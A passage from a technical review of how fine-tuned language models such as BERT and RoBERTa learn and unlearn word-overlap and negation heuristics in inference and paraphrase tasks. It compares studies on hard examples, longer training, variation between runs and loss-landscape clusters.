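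The more reliable a heuristic is, the larger the share of its apparent counterexamples that are likely to be labelling errors. Suppose annotators mislabelled 4% of the examples for which the heuristic is right. Among pairs with full word overlap, MNLI has 261 apparent counterexamples and about eight times as many entailments, so about 90 of the 261, or about a third, would be errors. For negation, Izmailov and colleagues' training set has 3,513 apparent counterexamples and 11,158 examples consistent with the heuristic, so about 460 of the 3,513, or 13%, would be errors. The 4% is only an assumption, and annotators don't make mistakes evenly across examples.

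Snijders and colleagues looked at the examples for which RoBERTa-large gave the correct label an average probability of at most 0.25. In SNLI, these often had wrong labels or no clear answer. In Adversarial NLI, such problems were less common, and the examples seemed to require harder reasoning, such as finding the relevant facts in a long passage or calculating with dates. These observations come from reading examples, not a count, but they suggest the main reason for low confidence varies between datasets.

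They also trained RoBERTa-large on sets of 4,000 examples. A mixture of easy and medium examples gave 86.0% accuracy on SNLI and 76.2% on MNLI, which wasn't in the training data. A mixture of the two hardest groups gave 33.6% and 32.7%, no better than guessing. Wrong labels could have caused the low accuracy, but so could the absence of easy examples, since RoBERTa also failed to learn from small ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande.

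Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, tried to separate the reasons examples are learned late by measuring when a model forgets them. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on the first half until it got everything right, then continued training on the second half alone. For each example in the first half, they recorded the point after which the model always got it wrong.

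In their image experiments, the model quickly forgot mislabelled examples, slowly forgot rare ones, and mostly retained those that were only complex. This makes sense because the second half contains new examples that support the complex patterns but none that support a particular wrong label. When the model first learned an example was a poorer guide to whether it was mislabelled, since many mislabelled CIFAR-10 images took no longer to learn than correctly labelled ones.

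Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure with BERT on SST-2's film-review sentences. They list ten sentences that BERT had forgotten by the third epoch of training on the second half, and all ten have wrong labels. One is "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", labeled "negative".

Models can also quickly forget examples with correct labels. In a simplified task with only horses and aeroplanes, the earliest forgotten images included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. These images were correctly labelled but contradicted a heuristic based on the background. Forgetting during training on a second half of the data can therefore help separate mislabelled examples from rare or complex ones, but it may group counterexamples with the mislabelled ones.

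### Usable information and the regions of a data map

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured difficulty on held-out examples, which a model can't memorise. They fine-tuned one copy of a model normally and another with the text removed, so that the second could learn only how common each label is. The pointwise usable information of an example with text $x$ and label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y),$$

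where $g'[x](y)$ is the probability that the normal model gives to the correct label and $g[\varnothing](y)$ is the probability from the model without text. With three equally common labels, an example scores 1.43 bits if the normal model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and −1.74 bits if it gives 0.1.

On a data map of SNLI's test set, drawn with DistilBERT, average pointwise V-information (PVI) was highest for easy-to-learn examples, lower for ambiguous ones and lowest for hard-to-learn ones. This does little to explain why some examples are harder to learn, because PVI and the map's confidence measure both rise with the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

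Removing parts of the text is more informative. With the full text, BERT had between 1.06 and 1.31 bits of information per example, depending on the label. With the hypothesis alone, it had 0.55 to 0.59, roughly half. With only the words the two sentences share, it had 0.42 bits for entailments, 0.30 for contradictions and 0.18 for neutral pairs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also grouped the pairs by how many words they share, and found that entailments with no words in common were the hardest group and contradictions with no words in common were the easiest. Those entailments aren't counterexamples in the sense used here, because they lack the feature that would trigger the overlap heuristic. The missing overlap may even point towards contradiction. The table tennis pair, which shares almost no words, is difficult in this way. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues count such pairs as minority examples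 too, so the hard examples match the minority examples more closely than they match the counterexamples.

*Competency Problems* (2021) tested every word in SNLI for a statistical link to a label. It compared the ambiguous examples, after balancing their labels, with a random sample of the same size, and found that far fewer words in the ambiguous set had a detectable link.

That result shows that the ambiguous region has weaker artifacts, but not that it consists of counterexamples. If the region consisted of counterexamples, the links between words and labels would reverse. "Not" would predict that a pair is *not* a contradiction, and the test would detect that too. Weak links in both directions suggest that consistent examples and counterexamples are closer to balance in this region, as they are in the forgettable examples.

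### New examples from the ambiguous region

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) argue that ambiguous examples capture under-represented counterexamples, and built a new dataset from such examples. They started with the quarter of MNLI that was most ambiguous for RoBERTa-large. For each example, they found the four with the same label that were most similar in the model's internal representation, and gave all five to GPT-3 as a pattern for writing new pairs. They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most between epochs. Crowd workers then labelled these from scratch and corrected the wording of a few.

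The finished dataset has 107,885 pairs. RoBERTa-large scored 89.3% on HANS after training on WANLI, compared with 78.1% after training on MNLI, which has nearly four times as many examples. Since half of HANS fits the heuristic, an overall score of 89.3% means at least 78.6% on the counterexamples. Accuracy also rose from 68.5% to 72.7% on NLI Diagnostics and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI. A general reluctance to answer "entailment" is a less likely explanation here than for the forgettable examples, because 37% of WANLI's training examples are entailments, slightly more than in MNLI.

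When Liu and colleagues trained on MNLI and WANLI together, accuracy on HANS was only 82.0%. The combined set still contained all of WANLI's examples, so adding MNLI's mostly easy examples made the model worse on HANS. This fits the idea that the proportion of counterexamples matters, not only their number.

However, WANLI doesn't show that the original ambiguous examples were counterexamples. GPT-3 wrote new sentences and people labeled them, so a wrong label on an MNLI example didn't automatically carry over to the new examples generated from it. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to build a second dataset from easy or random examples, which would have shown how much of the gain came from starting with ambiguous ones. WANLI also has artifacts. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on it, compared with 49.6% on a version of MNLI cut to the same size, and "not" and "no" are still detectably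 correlated with labels.

### What a direct count would need

The numbers in *Just Train Twice* (2021) allow a rough count for one heuristic. The method trains a model briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. On MNLI, these were about 30% of the data, judging by the published figures. The same figures give the approximate share of each group that the early model got wrong:

| Label | With a negation word | Without one |
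|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 35% | 22% |
| Neutral | 67% | 33% |
| Contradiction | 6% | 41% |

For each label, negation clearly shifts the early model's error rate in the direction the heuristic predicts. The model misclassifies neutral pairs with a negation word twice as often as those without one. But neutral and entailed pairs with a negation word are so rare that they make up only about 3% of its errors. Contradictions without a negation word, which simply lack the usual clue, account for more than a third.

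Counterexamples to this heuristic tend to be hard, but they are a minority of the hard examples. A longer list of negation words would raise the 3%, and other heuristics would explain more of the errors. "Hard-to-learn" still doesn't mean "counter to the heuristic", and "ambiguous" is a safer label for data with weaker artifacts. Treating hard examples as counterexamples works best for a weak model's confident errors, 86% of which had the expected surface features before anyone had checked the labels.

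To count directly how many late-learned examples are counterexamples, researchers would have to define the heuristic from the text alone, before looking at any model's errors. They would also need the model's predictions for each example at every epoch, to distinguish examples learned late from those on which the predictions keep changing. Several annotators would then relabel random samples of early-learned and late-learned examples, both with and without the feature, without seeing the original labels. Comparing examples with the same label and similar length would help separate the effect of the heuristic from other kinds of difficulty.

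SNLI's development set already has labels from several annotators, and Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that one can draw a data map of held-out examples. But only 0.2% of SNLI's non-entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, so the development set's roughly 10,000 pairs include only about a dozen counterexamples. A count for word overlap would therefore need new labels for training examples.

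## Training classifiers for more epochs

If a model learns the counterexamples late, the simplest remedy is to train it for longer. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for 20 epochs instead of the usual three or four, and Bandel and colleagues compared models after one epoch and after six. Both found that models keep relying less on word overlap after development accuracy has nearly stopped rising. The benefit varies widely, though. RoBERTa gained more than 30 points on part of HANS in one comparison and nothing on the full set in another, and the number of epochs may not explain all of these gains.

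### Twenty epochs on MNLI and QQP

Tu and colleagues trained the base and large versions of both models on MNLI and on QQP, five times each. They tested the MNLI models on HANS and the QQP models on 677 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. For BERT-base, they also measured accuracy after every epoch. Accuracy on the two development sets levelled off around epoch 3, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about epoch 10. Tu and colleagues reported an improvement of more than 30%. This must be a relative figure, because a model that always follows the heuristic scores 50% on HANS, and BERT-base ended at 62.5%.

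The table gives the accuracies they report for the finished models. The first row has results that other groups had published for shorter runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, shorter runs | 84.0 | 53.8 | 90.5 | 33.5 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |
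| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |

The gain on HANS was uneven across versions of the overlap heuristic. In the two narrower versions, the hypothesis is either an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the general version, 59.1% on grammatical units and 52.7% on unbroken stretches, barely above chance. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9% respectively. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to MNLI, where about 85% of the counterexamples are of the general kind and only about 110 are of the other two.

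### The counterexamples in the training data

They explain the late improvement by saying that pre-trained models can learn from very few counterexamples, but only after many passes over the data. They found 727 pairs in MNLI (0.19%) where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it, and 247 pairs in QQP (0.07%) where the two questions use the same words but differ in meaning. When BERT is trained with batches of 32, one of the 727 MNLI pairs appears about every 17 steps.

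Other groups get different counts of the counterexamples in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found 261, and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* reports 241, of which 172 are contradictions and 69 are neutral. The counts presumably differ because the groups treated capital letters, punctuation and repeated words differently. By any of these counts, the counterexamples make up less than 0.2% of the data.

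To test whether the models depend on such examples, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those in which the largest share of hypothesis words also occur in the premise. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. When they had removed 6.4% of the training set, most pre-trained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pre-training, although RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. Longer training therefore seems to help BERT and RoBERTa only if the training data contain examples that contradict the heuristic.

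But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, roughly 35 times the 727. Most of the removed pairs had high but incomplete overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that the 727 are enough on their own. In a narrower experiment on QQP, they trained BERT on QQP together with several inference datasets, which raised its PAWS accuracy to 45.9%. Leaving out 228 non-paraphrases with full overlap lowered accuracy to 38.2%, while leaving out 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. A few hundred examples among 364,000 therefore accounted for about six points of PAWS accuracy, at least with this kind of joint training.

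Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, reached the opposite conclusion about MNLI. They repeated Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' two-stage training with BERT and RoBERTa. The second stage used the examples that a bag-of-words model forgets. Removing 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap from that stage changed HANS accuracy only from 73.8% to 71.7% for BERT, and from 78.9% to 79.1% for RoBERTa. They infer that such pairs aren't the main reason the method works.

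Their results for the two halves of HANS fit Tu's account better than this conclusion suggests. BERT's accuracy on the counterexamples fell by 5.6 points and RoBERTa's by 3.6, but both improved on the consistent examples, which hid much of the loss in the overall score. When Rajaee and colleagues removed all 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap, RoBERTa lost 8.9 points on the counterexamples. The models had already trained on these pairs three times during the first stage, so they could have learned from them before the removal.

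### Slow loss on high-overlap pairs

Tu and colleagues also tracked the loss on MNLI's own high-overlap, non-entailed training pairs. It took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, much longer than the average loss. On development pairs of the same kind, accuracy rose until about epoch 10, compared with about epoch 5 for the whole development set. The development pairs are better evidence because BERT couldn't have memorised them.

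In this measurement, however, "high overlap" meant at least 80%, and most such pairs may not trigger the heuristic. Rajaee and colleagues tested models trained for three epochs on SNLI pairs grouped by overlap. With full overlap, BERT got 99.7% of the entailed pairs right and 13.3% of the non-entailed pairs. With overlap between 80% and just under 100%, it got 92.9% and 83.0%. One hypothesis word missing from the premise is usually enough to stop BERT from predicting entailment. Wrong labels can't account for the 70-point difference on non-entailed pairs, though some of the full-overlap pairs surely have them.

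Among the forgettable pairs that Rajaee and colleagues used in their second stage, only about one in eight of the high-overlap non-entailment pairs had full overlap. If MNLI as a whole has a similar mix, then Tu's loss curve mainly describes pairs whose sentences differ by a word or two, and the strict form of the heuristic only partly explains why those pairs are slow to learn.

Tu and colleagues also report that in these runs, loss on the development set rose during the later epochs while accuracy there stayed almost the same. They suggest that the model became less confident without changing its answers. Stopping when development loss began to rise would therefore have ended training while accuracy on the high-overlap pairs was still improving.

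### Why PAWS improves less

Longer training raised BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS only from 33.5% to 36.1%. One reason is that QQP has fewer counterexamples, and another is that PAWS pairs are harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set and tested them on the rest. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS the models improved slowly and had difficulty reaching 90% even with all the training examples.

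Because HANS pairs come from templates, a model that has seen each pattern a few times can classify the rest. PAWS questions, such as "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?", are more varied. They average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and their grammatical structure is deeper. BERT and RoBERTa both got worse on PAWS as sentences became longer and more deeply nested. If 12,000 such examples are barely enough, 247 are probably too few, no matter how many times the model sees them.

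In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained BERT on QQP for 40,000 steps of 256 pairs each, or about 28 epochs. The model still classified only 14.8% of the PAWS non-paraphrases correctly.

Small changes in PAWS accuracy are also hard to interpret, because a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score 71.8%, far above every model in the table. BERT without pre-training scored 40.6%, higher than pre-trained BERT, although it was nearly eight points worse on QQP. It probably applied the heuristic less consistently rather than understanding word order better.

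### One epoch and six epochs

Bandel and colleagues call the difference between a model's accuracy on consistent examples and on counterexamples its HEUR score. They fine-tuned each model six times and report the median. They used the 10,000 HANS pairs that test the general overlap heuristic for inference, and PAWS for paraphrase. For question answering, they built a test called ALSQA. Some questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the passage, and a model could guess which ones by checking whether the question shares words with the passage. Crowd workers reworded 365 questions so that nearly all their content words appear in the passage. The model has to decide whether each question has an answer, and about half do.

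A short calculation shows why HEUR can fall sharply while a model barely improves. Let $p$ be the share of entailed pairs for which the model answers "entailment", and $q$ the share of non-entailed pairs for which it gives the same answer. Accuracy is $p$ on the first group and $1-q$ on the second, so

$$\mathrm{HEUR} = p + q - 1, \qquad \text{mean accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q).$$

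HEUR depends on how often the model answers "entailment" overall, while the mean depends on whether it gives that answer more often when "entailment" is correct. HEUR is zero both for a model that picks either label with equal probability and for a model that is always right.

The table adds the mean of the two halves to the published figures. Each cell gives the value after one epoch, then after six.

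| Task and model | Development | Consistent | Counterexamples | HEUR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: BERT-base | 83.8 / 84.5 | 97.3 / 62.0 | 3.6 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 18.5 | 50.5 / 52.8 |
| Inference: BERT-large | 84.9 / 85.8 | 91.1 / 82.6 | 27.6 / 68.0 | 63.5 / 14.6 | 59.4 / 75.3 |
| Inference: RoBERTa-base | 85.9 / 87.1 | 99.4 / 98.0 | 9.7 / 76.8 | 89.7 / 21.2 | 54.6 / 87.4 |
| Inference: RoBERTa-large | 87.8 / 89.3 | 99.8 / 99.6 | 81.4 / 92.4 | 18.4 / 7.2 | 90.6 / 96.0 |
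| Paraphrase: RoBERTa-base | 89.4 / 91.6 | 93.7 / 90.1 | 9.3 / 21.9 | 84.4 / 68.2 | 51.5 / 56.0 |
| Paraphrase: RoBERTa-large | 89.1 / 91.9 | 95.0 / 94.8 | 19.0 / 23.9 | 76.0 / 70.9 | 57.0 / 59.4 |
| Paraphrase: ELECTRA-base | 90.0 / 91.8 | 89.3 / 89.5 | 17.5 / 35.1 | 71.8 / 54.4 | 53.4 / 62.3 |
| Paraphrase: ELECTRA-large | 90.8 / 92.5 | 98.4 / 93.7 | 23.9 / 42.0 | 74.5 / 51.7 | 61.2 / 67.9 |
| Answerability: ELECTRA-base | 83.5 / 83.5 | 90.8 / 90.5 | 53.7 / 54.6 | 37.1 / 35.9 | 72.3 / 72.6 |
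| Answerability: ELECTRA-large | 90.3 / 91.0 | 89.5 / 91.1 | 71.4 / 72.3 | 18.1 / 18.8 | 80.5 / 81.7 |

(For RoBERTa-large after six epochs of inference training, the published HEUR is 4.2, but the two accuracies beside it differ by 7.2.)

The HEUR column falls from around 90 to around 20 for both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, but RoBERTa-base learned to separate entailed pairs from the others far better. After six epochs, it answered "entailment" for 98.0% of the entailed pairs and 23.2% of the others, so it still got nearly all the pairs right where the heuristic works and had learned most of the exceptions. BERT-base answered "entailment" for 62.0% of the entailed pairs and 56.5% of the others, so it could hardly tell them apart.

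The smaller versions of BERT resemble BERT-base. The tiny version, with 4 million parameters, kept the heuristic almost completely, and its HEUR fell only from 99.7 to 94.9. HEUR fell a lot in the next two sizes, but their mean accuracy stayed between 49% and 53%. Six epochs weakened the heuristic in most of these models, but only BERT-large and the two RoBERTa models became clearly better at distinguishing the pairs.

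For paraphrase, the counterexample scores rose by 5 to 18 points but stayed below 50%. The best model, ELECTRA-large, classified 56.6% of all PAWS pairs correctly, less than it would have scored by labeling every pair a non-paraphrase.

For answerability, the two models in the table and ELECTRA-small all had HEUR scores after six epochs within about a point of their scores after one. Each half of ALSQA has fewer than 200 questions, so a point is about two questions. Bandel and colleagues also trained models to mark the answer in the passage instead of deciding whether there was one. With this method, ELECTRA's HEUR fell by 5 to 16 points, but RoBERTa's rose slightly, from 18.9 to 20.2 for base and from 11.2 to 13.8 for large.

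They suspect that some of these models had already dropped much of the heuristic before the end of the first epoch. Halfway through that epoch, ELECTRA-large's development accuracy was only 1.1 points lower than at the end of it, but its HEUR was 3.7 points higher than at the end of training. ELECTRA-large's accuracy on unanswerable questions also supports this. It was already 71.4% after one epoch, so the model had much less of a heuristic left to lose than BERT did on HANS.

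### Is the effect marginal?

Tu and colleagues call the benefit of longer fine-tuning significant, but Bandel and colleagues describe them as finding only a marginal benefit from larger models and longer fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues use "marginal" for the small gain that larger models and more pre-training data bring on PAWS. Bandel and colleagues present the consistent and much larger benefit in their own experiments as a correction.

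The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to measure, since a drop of 75 points in HEUR sounds much bigger than a rise of about nine points on HANS. Comparing accuracy reverses the order for BERT-base on the general overlap part of HANS, where Tu's 75.8% is 23 points higher than the mean of 52.8% from Bandel's figures. For RoBERTa-base the two groups nearly agree, with 88.5% and 87.4%. They also nearly agree on PAWS, where RoBERTa-base got 42.6% in Tu's experiment and about 41% in Bandel's, after adjusting for the unequal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

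BERT-base may have needed more than six epochs. Its accuracy on HANS also varies a lot from run to run, even though *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that 100 runs all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. The effect of longer training is large for RoBERTa-base on HANS, small for most models on PAWS, and close to zero for answerability, so whether it counts as marginal depends on the model and the task.

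### Schedules and baselines

Neither paper isolates the number of epochs completely. One thing that changes along with it is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In Bandel's runs, it rose during the first 6% of training and then fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the end of the sixth epoch. After one epoch it was still at

$$\frac{1 - 1/6}{1 - 0.06} \approx 89\%$$

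of its maximum. The one-epoch models are therefore snapshots from an unfinished run, and not models that someone trained for one epoch and would then have used. Weights often settle as the learning rate falls, so a complete one-epoch run might have relied less on the heuristic than these snapshots did.

Tu and colleagues' baseline has a related problem, because the 53.8% they compare with their own 62.5% comes from another group's BERT, and such figures vary a lot. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, got 52% on HANS after three epochs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* reported an average of 57%. Rajaee and colleagues got 63.9%, more than Tu's models reached after up to 20 epochs. The curves within Tu's own runs avoid this problem, but they don't show what a complete three-epoch run would have achieved.

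Rajaee and colleagues made that comparison themselves, with three runs for each setting:

| | MNLI | HANS consistent | HANS counterexamples | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 3 epochs | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 |
| BERT, 20 epochs | 83.4 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, 3 epochs | 87.2 | 98.5 | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| RoBERTa, 20 epochs | 86.9 | 97.8 | 48.2 | 73.0 |

The 17 extra epochs improved BERT by about as much as results vary between runs, and didn't improve RoBERTa. On WANLI, whose sentences don't come from templates, BERT improved by 1.1 points and RoBERTa by 0.6. The 20-epoch results are close to Tu's for both models, but the two groups disagree on how well the models perform after a short run.

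Different learning-rate schedules could explain why the two papers' results differ. A three-epoch run whose learning rate falls to zero might reach the point that a 20-epoch run, with its rate still high, reaches only around epoch 10. Neither paper describes its schedule in enough detail to check this. A proper test would train separate models for one, three, six, ten and twenty epochs, each with a complete schedule, and repeat this with a constant rate. There is some evidence that the schedule isn't the whole explanation. Min and colleagues mention that training BERT for more than ten epochs, at the same learning rate as their three-epoch runs, significantly improved its accuracy on HANS, but they give no figures.

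Longer training also did little to improve accuracy on entailed pairs that share few or no words, which Ethayarajh and colleagues had found hard. On SNLI pairs with less than 20% word overlap, BERT trained for three epochs got 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. Rajaee and colleagues found that their 20-epoch models behaved much like the three-epoch ones on such pairs.

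### Templates and checkpoints

HANS is built from templates, which makes its scores less precise than 30,000 examples would suggest. It has thirty kinds of sentence pair with 1,000 examples each, and *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) found that the model's predictions for whole groups of these examples change together during training. On MNLI, predictions for different examples are almost independent. If a model goes from getting one kind of HANS pair entirely wrong to getting it entirely right, its overall score rises by 3.3 points. The difference between Tu's BERT and its baseline could therefore come from fewer than three of the fifteen kinds of counterexample.

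Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for five epochs and tested it every 500 steps. HANS accuracy started to rise long after MNLI accuracy had levelled off. By the end, BERT correctly classified 86.7% of the pairs that swap subject and object, but only about 33% of those that depend on words like "if" ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The actor ran"). It never improved on some other kinds of pairs. A HANS score can therefore rise because the model has learned two or three constructions well, even if it hasn't become better at handling word order in general.

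The choice of checkpoint adds more noise. Tu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best development accuracy from each run. That accuracy barely changes after epoch 3, so small random differences could decide whether they tested a model from epoch 4 or epoch 18. Their averages probably mix models from before and after the rise on HANS, which would make long training look less useful than it was. They also conclude that development accuracy isn't enough to choose a robust model. Bandel's fixed checkpoints avoid this problem.

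### Inside a model that stops following the heuristic

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked at what changes inside BERT during the late rise. They switched off as many attention heads as they could while keeping the model's predictions on MNLI roughly the same. An attention head is a small component that passes information from some words to others. With 70% of its components switched off, the model still got 74% to 76% of MNLI right, but it followed the heuristics on almost every kind of HANS pair.

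Nine attention heads survived in every version the researchers tried, and they were already important just before accuracy on HANS began to rise. Four of them mainly connect words that appear in both sentences. Switching off three of the nine made BERT less robust, reducing accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6% while lowering MNLI accuracy by only 2.9 points.

BERT's later, better rule therefore depends on the parts of the model that supported the heuristic. This makes sense, because a model has to detect that "doctor" and "lawyer" occur in both sentences before it can check whether they have changed places. "Abandoning" the heuristic describes the model's answers better than its internal workings, because the model still detects overlap and additional heads use that information to produce a different answer.

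### Newer and larger models

Bhaskar's RoBERTa also improved late on HANS, ending with 99.4% on subject-object swaps and 83.1% on the "if" sentences. GPT-2 did much worse. After ten epochs, it scored above 30% on only one kind of counterexample, and its accuracy on some of the consistent pairs had started to fall.

There is less evidence on larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as a classifier on MNLI, then trained it on up to 73,080 more examples. Some of these additional sets came from MNLI, so the model saw some of its training data again. Its accuracy on HANS showed no consistent trend across settings. But 73,080 examples are less than a fifth of an epoch, so we can infer little from this about what ten more epochs would do.

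The longest runs with large models used tiny training sets. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) trained OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters for 40 epochs on at most 128 examples, and tested them on the general overlap part of HANS. They kept the learning rate constant after the first 10% of training. Accuracy on HANS still changed sharply within some runs, in a few cases after about 75 steps, so a falling learning rate can't be the only cause of late changes. With 128 examples, an epoch has four steps, so step 75 comes in the 19th epoch, whereas BERT would have seen less than 1% of MNLI after 75 steps.

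These results also complicate Tu's explanation. A random sample of 128 MNLI pairs will usually contain no counterexample with full overlap. Yet when Mosbach and colleagues trained OPT models with 6.7 billion parameters or more on 16 examples and picked the checkpoint that did best on HANS, many of the models did about as well on HANS as on MNLI. BERT and RoBERTa seem to need counterexamples in their fine-tuning data, but a larger model may already have learned enough about word order in pre-training to do without them.

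However, picking the checkpoint by its HANS score inflates the result. When Mosbach and colleagues picked checkpoints by accuracy on the original task instead, only the largest models did well on HANS. Taking the last checkpoint often worked for models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, but usually gave poor results for those trained on MNLI. Accuracy on fifty HANS pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set, so fifty pairs were enough to find the good checkpoints in a run. Fifty natural sentence pairs might be a less reliable guide, because a model's predictions on them don't change together as its predictions on HANS's templated pairs do.

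## Differences between runs, and the case for stopping early

Two copies of BERT trained on MNLI with the same settings and number of epochs can score almost the same on the development set but differ by more than 40 points on HANS counterexamples. Comparing short and long training therefore requires several runs of each. Some research on rare groups of examples recommends stopping early, which also complicates the advice to train longer.

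### A hundred copies of BERT

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, researchers fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. All runs started from the same pre-trained weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On MNLI's development set, where accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On the HANS counterexamples, accuracy (in percent) varied much more:

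| HANS counterexamples | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| General word overlap, all kinds | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – extra prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – passive sentence | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise | 3 | 13 | 24 |

All 100 runs scored at least 93% on each of the three groups of heuristic-consistent examples. They had therefore all learned the heuristic, but some applied it to word-overlap pairs much less often than others.

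The standard deviation between runs was 12 points on the general word-overlap counterexamples, so with five runs per setting, two averages could easily differ by 15 points by chance. Tu and colleagues' gain from longer training looks larger than that. Their BERT-base averaged 75.8% over both halves of this part of HANS, so it must have got at least 51.6% of the counterexamples right, compared with 28% here. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, although differences in set-up could account for some of it.

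Pre-training is another source of variation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data order, then fine-tuned each copy five times. Accuracy on the HANS counterexamples varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pre-trained copy. Two models fine-tuned from the same copy gave the same answer to 88.3% of the counterexamples, compared with 81.9% for models from different copies.

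Both figures look high because most models give the heuristic's answer most of the time. The 100 runs got about 15% of the counterexamples right on average, and two models with that accuracy would agree on about 75% of them even if their answers were unrelated. Most studies of BERT start from the one copy that Google released, so some of their findings may apply only to that copy.

### Two regions of low loss

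The researchers who trained the 100 models suspect that BERT's loss has many local minima, sets of weights from which any small change raises the loss. Which one a run ends in would then depend on chance. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined this idea using the same 100 models.

They blended pairs of models by taking a weighted average of their weights, $\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$, and measured the loss $L$ on ordinary MNLI development pairs as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. If two good models have bad blends between them, a barrier separates them. Its height is

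$$\max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

They measured the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, which they call the convexity gap. Grouping the models by this distance gave a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12. On the general word-overlap counterexamples, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%.

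The models in the larger cluster still relied on heuristics, since 30.1% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. They also tended to do worse than the smaller cluster's models on counterexamples whose hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise. A model can apply that version of the heuristic only if it recognises grammatical units, so Juneja and colleagues describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered set of words.

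The published figures imply that the difference between the two clusters accounts for only about 29% of the total variance between runs. The standard deviation within the larger cluster was 11 points, so a run can do badly on HANS without being in the smaller cluster.

### Can more training move a run out?

Juneja and colleagues trained models on QQP for three epochs and clustered them at three points during training. Models near the border of the smaller, more heuristic cluster drifted towards the larger one. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it. The researchers conclude that the central models in the smaller cluster are trapped and don't simply need more training.

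Three epochs are too few to show whether longer training would move a model from one cluster to the other. Google's training script normally lowers the learning rate to zero by the end of a run, so a model settles even if a longer run would have moved it. The two QQP clusters also differed by only 1.2 points in F1 on PAWS, so switching clusters would barely change how much a model relies on the word-overlap heuristic. The MNLI clusters differ by 20 points, but the published analysis covers only finished models.

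A barrier on the straight line between two models doesn't have to stop training either, because training can take a curved path. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between heuristic and better models along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. But the loss on HANS counterexamples rose along these paths, and a nearly constant MNLI loss does little to push a model along them.

The long runs in other studies don't show whether more training would change the heuristic models, because nobody checked which cluster those runs were in. If 12% of runs end up in the smaller cluster, a set of five has about an even chance of containing none. Bandel and colleagues reported the median of six runs, which could hide one or two that never improved. The weights of all 100 MNLI models are public, so researchers could test this directly by training the 12 heuristic models for many more epochs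 with a fresh learning rate.

The problem may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa models showed no clear clusters, and RoBERTa-base was among the models that gained most from longer training in Bandel and colleagues' experiments. Even with BERT, the clusters nearly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone before training the whole network. But accuracy on HANS changed only slightly, so the models still relied on the heuristic even without the barriers.

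### Fitting rare groups without learning from them

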